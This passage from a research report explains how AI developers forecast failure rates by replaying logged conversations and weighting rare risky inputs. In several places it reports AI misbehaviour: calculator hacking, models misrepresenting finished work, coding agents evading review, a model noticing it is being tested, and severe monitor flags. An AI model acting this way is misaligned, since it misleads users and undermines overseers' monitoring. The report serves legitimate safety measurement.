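The team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. One fixed a mistake in the challenge-set forecasts and made them more accurate. The other raised GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts from the registered 74 per 100,000 to 267.7. Both mistakes had made the replays look better. Williams and colleagues therefore say the final result against the challenge sets should not count as confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05.

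The replays scored slightly better than the old rates on average in the April version, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they scored slightly worse in the other two versions. The scoring gives common failures the most weight, and three categories largely decided the final result. The replays gained a lot on tool results, lost slightly more than that on fabricated facts, and also lost on calculator hacking. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and the 54% but left out this comparison.

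Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a method that assumes no change. The replay forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Splitting the categories this way favours the replays, because the old rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. A developer also can't know before release which group a category will fall into. Still, a developer who assumes no change will never predict an increase, and the replays did predict one for tool results, which became three times as common.

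### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model or because the replay environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The error then splits into two ratios:

forecast ÷ real rate = (GPT-5.4 on old prefixes ÷ GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes) × (GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes ÷ GPT-5.4 in use)

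In the first ratio, the model and the environment stay the same and only the prefixes differ. In the second, the conversations come from the same deployment and only the environment differs. The two errors can partly cancel, for example when the old prefixes make a forecast too high and the environment makes it too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate responses and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed that difference. Tools are a harder problem because their results depend on files and websites that keep changing. The team has experimented with using a language model to imitate the tools.

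The distance and ratio bounds described earlier don't cover this kind of error, because an unfaithful environment changes the failure probability within each class of demand. They apply only to the part of the error caused by the prefixes, which was the smaller part of the largest errors. That result comes from two consecutive models in the same product, which people used in much the same way. Williams and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

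Some of the environment's bias is stable across models, which suggests a way to reduce it. Replays of GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000 when the real rate was 56.0, and replays of GPT-5.4 gave 36.5 when the real rate was 63.4. The replayed rate barely changed between the two models. Applying that small change to GPT-5.2's real rate gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the real rate than 36.5. The adjustment can also make a forecast worse. For sexual content, it lowers the forecast from 92 to about 81, when the real rate was 110.

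OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) relies on the same idea and compares one simulation with another. It also repeats the same-model check with GPT-5.5. For unacceptable content, the median error from the environment was a factor of 1.2, and most of the errors were small enough to be noise. For misaligned behaviour, the median was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be noise.

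### Choosing the time window

The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from December 11 to January 31, and the team measured GPT-5.4's real failure rates from March 12 to 26. When the measurement began, the newest prefixes were almost six weeks old and the oldest were three months old. Williams and colleagues chose a long window to cover more kinds of conversation and even out seasonal patterns, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

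They came to this view after tracking the failure rates of earlier models over time. In the median category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. The change between models was greater only for the largest variations, those above the 75th percentile.

Variation within a deployment can't come from replacing the model. Users may have brought different requests because of a school holiday, a news event or a new feature. OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments while the models were in use. The analysis can't separate these causes, but the variation doesn't all come from the input distribution, because a system-prompt update changes how the model responds to the same request.

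Some of the variation in failure rates over time is probably sampling noise. About 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations over seven and a half weeks is roughly 27,000 a week. A failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses would appear about three times in a week's sample, and chance alone could easily change that count to one or five. The evidence for a shorter window is also indirect, because the team compared failure rates over time, not forecasts made from different windows.

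A recent window still seems the better default for a service as large as ChatGPT, because the developer can draw a bigger sample from the last two weeks and lose little precision. A company with a few thousand conversations a week would have to accept either older data or a noisier estimate. A short window may also be unrepresentative if it falls in an unusual period, such as the end of December.

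The forecast also needs to state which dates it covers. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were for the second and third weeks after release, and if failure rates drift as much as they did under earlier models, a forecast that is right for those weeks could be wrong two months later. Assuming that rates won't change would probably also work better with recent data, so a developer who uses only the last two weeks of the old model's failure rates may have a baseline that is even harder to beat.

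### Looking for new kinds of failure

A forecast covers only the categories on the list, so the method includes an audit. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. In a sample of 700,000 responses, a behaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times, and it has at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

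The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. That agrees with the prediction, but the calculation assumes that the audit detects every behaviour that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this is that the audit found calculator hacking when it was run retrospectively on a simulation of GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because calculator hacking was fairly common. For rarer behaviour, a uniform sample soon becomes too small, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

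### What a single response cannot show

Each replay ends after one response, so it leaves out how the user would have reacted. If the new model refuses a request that the old one granted, a real user might rephrase it, argue or give up. Rephrased requests would then make up a larger share of the new model's inputs, but the old conversations contain few of them.

The old model also wrote the earlier replies in the prefix. In the landlord example, the new model continues from three replies written by GPT-5.2, including any mistakes in them, whereas in use it would continue from its own. Comparing old and new prefixes captures part of this effect, because the prefixes from GPT-5.4's conversations contain its own replies. The effect can't have been very large for these 20 categories unless another difference between the prefixes cancelled it.

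Other failures develop over many turns. A chatbot may gradually encourage someone to depend on it without giving any single reply that a grader would flag. An agent that works for hours can move towards an unauthorized result through a series of permitted steps. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after incidents with it, and later wrote that a useful evaluation should match real use in the length of its tasks as well as their distribution.

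A replay also gives a failure rate per response, not per conversation. A conversation with 50 user messages is 50 times as likely to supply a sampled turn as a conversation with one, which is the right weighting for a rate per response. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI instead samples uniformly among conversations and regenerates the final response. If that means one response per conversation, long conversations count for less than in the paper, and the result is the failure rate for final responses only.

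In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, though they give no figures. Longer simulations need a simulated user, whose errors would add to those of the environment. The experiments also provide little evidence about failures that build up slowly, because the graders label only the last response.

### Later use and outside reaction

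OpenAI first published forecasts of this kind as a pilot in the GPT-5.4 card. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's responses would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 responses. After the team revised the pipeline in April, the estimate was 36.5 per 100,000. The real rate was 63.4, so the earlier and supposedly less realistic version was more accurate in this category.

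*GPT-5.4 is a substantial upgrade*, the first outside reaction, dismissed the results as an uninformative row of "four nines". That response is understandable, since 99.95% and 99.97% look almost the same, although the first means over 60% more violations. The GPT-5.6 card instead gives the number of violations per 100,000 responses. In *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the shift of attention from challenging prompts to real traffic because he thought typical performance matters more for most of this content.

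In the April system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI warned that some estimates had significant biases. In the replays, the new model appeared to fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI thought that removing personal details from the conversations might be causing false alarms. Removing those details could make replayed conversations differ from real ones in ways that affect one model more than another.

In the July card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the next family, would produce about the same amount of unacceptable content overall as GPT-5.5. The exceptions were a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful responses about mental health. OpenAI also expected Sol to misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. It tested each change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number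 of categories, so up to a tenth of the categories could appear to change by chance alone.

The same card does not compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes after release, although that comparison is the last step of the method. OpenAI had changed its pipeline so much since making the forecasts that it considered a fair comparison infeasible, and it promised to make one possible in future cards. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only release in these reports for which the team fixed its forecasts before seeing the outcomes and then checked them.

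OpenAI has also replayed its own employees' coding sessions, using simulated tools. These replays forecast more severe misbehaviour for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, and monitoring during internal use found increases of similar size. In September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and Sol. Its monitor raised 34 severe flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, although Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about internal use, because its employees give the agent different work than its customers do.

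## What usage records leave out, and public substitutes

A replay can draw only on conversations the company kept and may use. Williams and colleagues left OpenAI employees, users who had not let OpenAI train on their data, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to a user's history, out of the ChatGPT sample behind the GPT-5.4 forecasts. They also left out ChatGPT Enterprise, the API through which other companies' software reaches the models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their software couldn't process file attachments, so conversations with attachments were missing too.

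### Which way each gap biases the rate

The effect of a gap depends on its size and on how often the agent fails inside it. If the missing demands make up a share m of all use and fail k times as often as the logged ones, then

true failure rate = logged failure rate × (1 + m × (k − 1))

If 20% of demands are missing and fail twice as often as the rest, the true rate is 1.2 times the logged rate. If only 1% are missing but they fail 100 times as often, the true rate is about double. Williams and colleagues did not measure k for any of their exclusions, so the directions in this table are inferences.

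| Missing from the log | Likely error in the logged rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs and Temporary Chats | Too low for sensitive content | People who want privacy may raise more sensitive subjects |
| Enterprise customers | Unclear | Work tasks may be longer and harder, but companies may also restrict what the model can do |
| API traffic | Unclear, possibly large | One customer's program can send the same kind of request millions of times, under its own instructions |
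| File attachments | Too low for invented facts and planted instructions | Long documents are easy to misreport and may contain an attacker's text |
| Coding-agent sessions | Too low for harmful actions | A chat reply seldom deletes a file |
| Abandoned tasks | Too low | People give up when the agent is failing |
| Tasks nobody tries | Too low for a more capable successor | People avoid requests that they expect to fail |

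The effect of abandoned tasks is the easiest to quantify. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and published the logs with their code. The tool publishes no log of a session if the developer discards everything the agent produced. A language model rated the success of the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If developers abandoned 10% of all sessions and each of those scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9, or to 51.2 if they abandoned 30%. A company's own server logs don't have this gap because they include abandoned sessions.

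Usage logs omit tasks that users never tried. Suppose customer A's staff, from the earlier example, give a new agent a kind of work they never trusted the old one to do. If this work makes up 10% of demands and the agent fails on 20% of it, the overall failure rate rises from 0.31% to about 2.3%. Importance weighting can't correct for this, because the log has no examples of this work to reweight.

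There is some evidence that people's requests grow in this way. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), a model estimated these task lengths from a 0.1% sample of individual users who allowed training on their queries. The figure therefore leaves out users who opted out, as the ChatGPT log does.

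### A few heavy users

A failure rate per turn mostly describes the people who take the most turns. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed one week of GitHub Copilot's coding agent in June 2026, covering 3.2 million users. The median user took 11 turns that week, while the busiest tenth took at least 74 each. The paper sorted users into five types. "Coders", who mix reading, editing and running code, made up 30% of users and took a median of 50 turns. If every user had taken the median number of turns for their type, coders would have accounted for about 79% of all turns, and people who only asked questions, who were 7.6% of users, for less than 1%. The agent could therefore fail the people who only asked questions constantly with little effect on the overall rate.

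Turns from the same user also tend to share a codebase, standing instructions and habits of phrasing, so an agent that fails on one is more likely to fail on the next. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found that almost half the severe cases of agents evading review of their work came from one user.

How much this clustering widens the margin of error depends on how the assessor draws the sample. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time of OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, so a uniform sample of 200,000 conversations would rarely include the same person twice, and the assessor can reasonably treat the draws as independent. But suppose a small company's log holds 10,000 turns, 200 from each of 50 users, with a correlation of 0.05 between the outcomes of one user's turns. The correction given earlier for repeated runs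 divides the 10,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.05, which leaves the equivalent of about 900 independent turns. That number is smaller still if some users contribute many more turns than others.

Assessors can limit how much any one source contributes, but this changes the input distribution. About 16% of SWE-chat sessions come from the code repository of Entire, the company that makes the logging tool. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which builds simulated users from recorded sessions, takes at most eight sessions from any SWE-chat repository. This makes the test more varied, but a busy repository then counts for no more than one with eight sessions. An assessor who wants a failure rate per turn would have to reweight the results to match real use. To learn how the agent serves a typical user, an assessor could calculate each user's failure rate and average those.

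### Replaying an agent's surroundings

Files and websites may have changed since a coding agent's original session, and the new model may take different steps in the replay. If it opens a file that the old model never opened, the log won't contain that file's contents. Letting an unreleased model work on the live systems would solve this problem, but it could cause the harm that the replay is meant to forecast.

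Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex trajectories, the step-by-step records of agents working for OpenAI's employees. GPT-5.4 had produced the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the final turn, and GPT-5.4 also played the tools. To make its answers more realistic, the team gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- **The original trajectory.** If the new model makes the same tool call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result, including any temporary outage. This helps less when the new model takes a very different path.
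- **The code as it stood at the time.** The simulator gets a sealed copy of the codebase, including files that the developer hadn't yet committed. It can run any command that doesn't need the network and return the real output.
- **Past tool calls.** A searchable database of calls and responses from other conversations gives examples of what each tool normally returns.
- **Read-only network services.** The simulator can look up what a live service would return without changing anything on it.

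A second copy of GPT-5.4 then received the shared prefix and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no help, and in 49.5% when the simulator had all four kinds of help. If the two versions were indistinguishable, the figure would be 50%. The 11.6% figure shows that the judge could recognize a poor simulation.

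Even so, a result near 50% shows only that this judge couldn't tell the versions apart, not that an agent fails equally often in both. Williams and colleagues checked this more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. A stronger model might still notice what GPT-5.4 missed. In the later replays of coding tasks described above, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested far more often than the reasoning in the original sessions did.

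The team also sampled trajectories only from sessions for which it had the full state of the code, and all of these sessions came from OpenAI's staff. Johnston and colleagues call this workforce unrepresentative of the typical organization. Codex produces 99.8% of the output that OpenAI's employees generate with Codex and ChatGPT, compared with 63.3% for business customers and 16.5% for individuals.

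Small errors by the simulator could matter more in long sessions. The median Copilot session in Liu and colleagues' data has 13 tool calls, and the busiest tenth have more than 111. If a simulator gave an unrealistic answer to 1% of calls, independently each time, about 12% of 13-call sessions and 67% of 111-call sessions would contain at least one unrealistic answer.

### WildChat as a public substitute

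Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether a public collection could replace them. WildChat contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to release their anonymized chats. For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the team took 100,000 of these conversations, had the model rewrite the last response, and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

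Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, an average error would put the WildChat forecast at about 24 or 4, and the private-data forecast at about 18 or 6. Forecasts from WildChat were also right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That makes them a real but weak signal for choosing between two models.

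In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, occurred in the WildChat replays at a rate similar to its real one, although no conversation from 2023 could have contained it. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new model's peculiarities. But 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is a wide range for anyone who needs a precise estimate.

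Agent-like failures were much harder to forecast. Sheahan and Carroll identify six categories as most relevant to agents, including inventing tool results and misrepresenting finished work, and report errors about 37 times as large in these as in the other categories. That multiple is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across the eight categories of misalignment, which include all six, so the finding that errors were larger is more reliable than the size of the gap. They suggest a plausible explanation, which is that about 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% were a single greeting. Such chats give a model few chances to use tools or claim to have finished a long job. Even these six categories came from ChatGPT, and neither study compared WildChat with the failure rates of a coding agent.

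The results may not carry over to other companies either. WildChat came from people using OpenAI's models, and the team checked its forecasts only against OpenAI's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models also scored with Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence than agreement with real use, and both rankings could reflect general model quality. Another company would have to compare WildChat forecasts with its own logs to measure the error for its users.

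Outside researchers also lack the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge misalignment. Without it, Williams and colleagues' average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Newer chat collections fill some of WildChat's gaps. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses complete histories donated by 300 people, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) uses histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Because these histories link many conversations to one person, researchers could use them to measure clustering that can't be seen in WildChat's separate, anonymous sessions. But the first study required donors to have at least 100 past conversations, which excludes light users. Outside academics get only restricted access to the second study's data, because life events can identify a person even without a name.

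### Public records of coding agents

Several large collections of agent sessions appeared in 2026, nearly all of them about programming. The largest with full logs is *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026). It contains 635,886 sessions from May 2025 to September 2026, collected without asking developers to opt in because GitHub shows every session its cloud agents run on public repositories. The logs include prompts, reasoning and tool calls, and they cover failed sessions as well. The collection leaves out private repositories, repositories with fewer than ten stars, and agents that run on a developer's own computer. GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs.

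An assessor could use these logs to estimate how agents receive their work. For example, 29.5% of sessions began with a comment on a pull request (a proposed change to the code), 19.2% with a typed prompt and 18.0% with an assigned issue. Some shares are misleading, though. Requests for code review started 5.6% of sessions, but nearly all of these date from two weeks in late 2025. Richards and colleagues think GitHub recorded such requests as agent sessions only briefly. An assessor who used the 5.6% unadjusted would include a type of request that had almost disappeared from the log.

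Failures are harder to identify from these records than inputs are. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), which covers 7,581 pull requests, found that developers often assign the same issue to Copilot several times to explore different solutions. Some unmerged pull requests may therefore be good solutions rather than failures. The repeated attempts also share one task, so they are not independent demands.

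Other collections depend on what developers choose to publish. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of SWE-chat with chat histories that developers had saved in public repositories, for 20,574 sessions in total. Combining the sources adds variety, but neither contains private company code. Even fewer sessions can be replayed. *SWE-WhatIf* could use a SWE-chat session only if its starting code was still recoverable from a public repository.

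### Shares from aggregate usage studies

AI companies also publish statistics about use without releasing the conversations. A language model labels each conversation, and researchers see only the totals. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, covers consumer accounts up to July 2025. Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses the company's privacy-preserving analysis tool Clio, covers both the Claude chatbot and the API. For conversations from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) had Claude label how complex each task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether the task succeeded. These labels are more useful for estimating a failure rate than a list of topics would be.

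The table lists what each of the main sources could contribute to the shares in the formula.

| Source | Shares it could supply | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Richards and colleagues | How agent tasks begin, which tools agents use | Private code, local agents, most agents other than Copilot |
| Baumann and colleagues | Kinds of coding request, how often users object | Abandoned sessions, private code |
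| Liu and colleagues | Session lengths, tool failures, types of user | All prompts and code, use outside the United States |
| Johnston and colleagues | Codex use by type of customer, task length | Conversations that others could replay |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Topics of consumer chats | Business users |
| Anthropic | Tasks, complexity and autonomy | Conversations that others could replay, other companies' models |

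Published shares are most detailed for common tasks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February 2026. The rest was spread over many smaller tasks, and the classes that matter most for severe failures may be among the smallest. The mix also depends on the product and the date. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that people get more explanations from the chatbot than from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and that tax questions surge near filing deadlines. The sample for Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covers about a week in February, which is too short to average out such swings.

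Labelling errors can badly distort small shares. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a review of OpenAI's study, notes that the researchers checked their classifiers on only 149 WildChat conversations. Human labellers agreed moderately about the topic, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose a classifier wrongly labelled 0.5% of customer A's routine demands as hostile. The hostile share would appear to be 0.55% instead of 0.1%, and the estimated failure rate would rise from 0.31% to 0.40%.

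An assessor who combines a published share with a failure probability from another source also has to check that both use the same definitions. The agent in the earlier example completes 90% of tasks normally and 72% when a tool breaks, so estimating its overall failure rate requires knowing how often tools break. Liu and colleagues found tool failures in 9% of turns, which would give an overall failure rate of about 12%. But the example needs the share of tasks, not turns. Their 9% also includes failed builds, which may result from the agent's own faulty code. When they do, the tool is working properly and the failure is part of the agent's performance, not its input distribution.

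## Sampling where failures are likely and correcting for it

Even a log that contains each kind of demand in its true proportion has few of the demands that cause the rarest failures. Suppose 0.1% of an agent's demands are risky and the agent fails on 5% of them. These failures occur on 5 in 100,000 demands. A tester who draws 10,000 demands uniformly from the log gets about ten risky ones and, on average, half a failure. The tester has a 61% chance of seeing no such failure. If all 10,000 draws come from the risky class instead, the agent fails about 500 times.

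Those 500 failures give an estimated failure probability of 5% for the class, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. Multiplying by the 0.1% share gives 5 failures per 100,000 demands, plus or minus 0.4. Uniform sampling would need about 10.5 million draws to match that precision.

The margin assumes that the share of risky demands is right. If they actually make up 0.3% of use, they contribute 15 failures per 100,000 demands, and further testing within the class wouldn't reveal the error. The uncertainty is now in the share rather than the failure probability. The share is usually easier to estimate, because the assessor only has to classify logged demands, not run the agent. Even so, ten risky demands in 10,000 records are compatible with a share from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A million records would narrow the range to 0.094–0.106%, but the estimate could still be wrong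 if the classifier were faulty or new users made different demands.

Tests of the risky class also provide no evidence about the other 99.9% of demands, so concentrated sampling gives precise figures only for failures where the tester already suspects them. If the tester runs another 10,000 tests on the other demands and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 0.03%, or 30 per 100,000, which is six times the contribution of the risky class.

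### Stratification and importance weights

Stratified sampling means drawing a chosen number of tests from each class, then combining the measured failure rates with the real shares using the sum over classes given earlier. A class with share s, failure probability f and n tests adds s² × f(1 − f) ÷ n to the variance of the estimate. For a fixed total, the variance is lowest when each class gets tests in proportion to s × √(f(1 − f)). For customer A, 3,000 tests would be split into 1,998 routine demands, 974 complex ones and 28 hostile ones. The standard error is 0.078 percentage points, compared with 0.100 when the tests follow the shares. But 28 hostile tests give little protection if hostile use grows, so this plan is best only when the mix is known, while the padded plans described earlier guard against a wrong mix.

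Importance weighting applies the same correction to individual inputs by giving each test result a weight:

weight = probability of the input in use ÷ probability of the input in testing

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of tests. It is correct on average if every input that can occur in use and cause a failure has some chance of being tested.

Very uneven weights make the estimate unstable, because a few results can dominate it. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size:

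effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of tests. If the tester takes half of 10,000 tests from the risky class and half from the rest, risky demands have a weight of 0.002 and ordinary ones 1.998, and the effective sample size is about 5,000. About 250 risky demands fail, which again gives an estimate of 5 per 100,000. If a single ordinary demand also fails, the estimate rises to 25 per 100,000, and the effective sample size of the 251 failures is only 1.6. It was 250 before that failure, so a high effective sample size doesn't rule out a large failure region that the test has barely sampled.

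### Finding failure-prone inputs

When nobody knows which inputs are risky, a tester can use early failures to find them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers in nine templates to create about 100,000 versions of each. The algorithm samples some versions, identifies which values appear in the failures and makes those values more likely in the next round. After ten rounds, it mixes the learned distribution with the original one. If the original supplies 10% of the mixture, no correction weight can exceed 10.

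This works well when failures are concentrated. On one template, 82% of the failures of the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. On another template, the same model failed more often (on 2.6% of versions), the failures were more scattered, and the method saved no runs. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when most of several answers were wrong, which filters out sporadic errors and makes the remaining ones more concentrated.

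All versions of a problem were equally likely by definition, so the weights were exact. If real users asked about 2/7 twice as often, the failure rate on that template would rise by roughly 80%.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also worked with inputs whose probabilities they could calculate. They defined eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and random sequences of English words. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is drawn independently, so the probability of an input is the product of its tokens' probabilities. They estimated how often a small language model would rank a particular token as most likely to come next.

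To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and selected target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model runs, too few for uniform sampling to find most of the targets even once. Two methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely and used importance weighting to correct for the search. Two others fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and extrapolated to the rare event. The importance-weighting methods were the most accurate on average, and the simpler extrapolation method barely beat guessing a constant.

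Importance weighting can still fail when examples of the failure are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, where finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, although the output's probability is easy to estimate. Their experiments covered only single-token outputs from models with up to four layers. For an agent, the larger obstacle is that nobody can write down the probability that a customer will type a particular paragraph, so the weights have to come from broader classes of inputs or from a log.

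With an artificial input distribution, researchers can calculate the weights exactly, but it is unclear what the result means for real use. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turned random numbers into prompts using a model's vocabulary, then measured how often the tested model produced at least 20,000 tokens. Nemotron Nano 9B did so on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues present such figures as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment.

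### Random inputs and random outputs

A language model can give different answers to the same input, so whether an agent fails depends on both which input arrives and which output the model happens to generate. Suppose two agents each fail on one input in 1,000 on average. Agent A always fails on 0.1% of inputs and never on the rest, while agent B has a 0.1% chance of failing on any input. If the inputs agent A fails on become three times as common, its failure rate triples, while agent B's stays the same. Running one input repeatedly would expose agent B's failures but would probably miss agent A's.

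Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied how a model's outputs vary for the same input. They sampled 10,000 answers from each of five models to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

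To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The resulting estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near one in 10,000.

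The same study shows why a precise figure for one input is a poor guide to a failure rate. A second model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning roughly the same. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The lower estimate is uncertain because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check it, but this change matters far more than the sampling error at either wording. The requests came from a benchmark, and Angell and colleagues leave the distribution of real users' prompts to future work.

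Long outputs make the weights harder to control, because the weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is off by 5% in the same direction, the weight of a 200-token answer is off by a factor of about 17,000. Angell and colleagues limited this by switching back to the original model partway through an answer, so that every later ratio is one. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead trained a modified model to produce the rare event and used the effective sample size to decide how far that model could depart from the original.

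For events rarer than one in 10 million, Yang and colleagues report an average efficiency gain of over 800 times compared with ordinary sampling. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value in the average case. These tests used small models and outputs that a program could check. An agent's run can be much longer, and its tool results add randomness whose probabilities the tester may not know.

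### Extrapolating from a small set of queries

A developer can also forecast failures at scales too large to test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model's response shows a specified behaviour. A query with p = 0.001 will usually look safe in a test, even though the model can produce the behaviour in response to it.

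The method converts each p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple rule:

log(fraction of queries scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended the line to larger numbers of queries. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one query in 1,000 has at least 1 in 1,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The line implies that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have a probability of about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 50.

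They tested this on model-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using at most 1,000 queries to forecast the value for the worst query among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

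Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries in these experiments from the same distribution and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. A modest change in the proportions of different queries may cause only limited error in the forecast. If all the high-scoring queries became three times as common, 100,000 queries would carry the risk previously forecast for 300,000, and the worst probability in the example would rise from about 1 in 50 to 1 in 30. A new kind of query is a more serious problem, because the ten scores used to fit the line contain no information about it.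 Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past usage or a small trial release, but note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### Accelerated testing of self-driving cars

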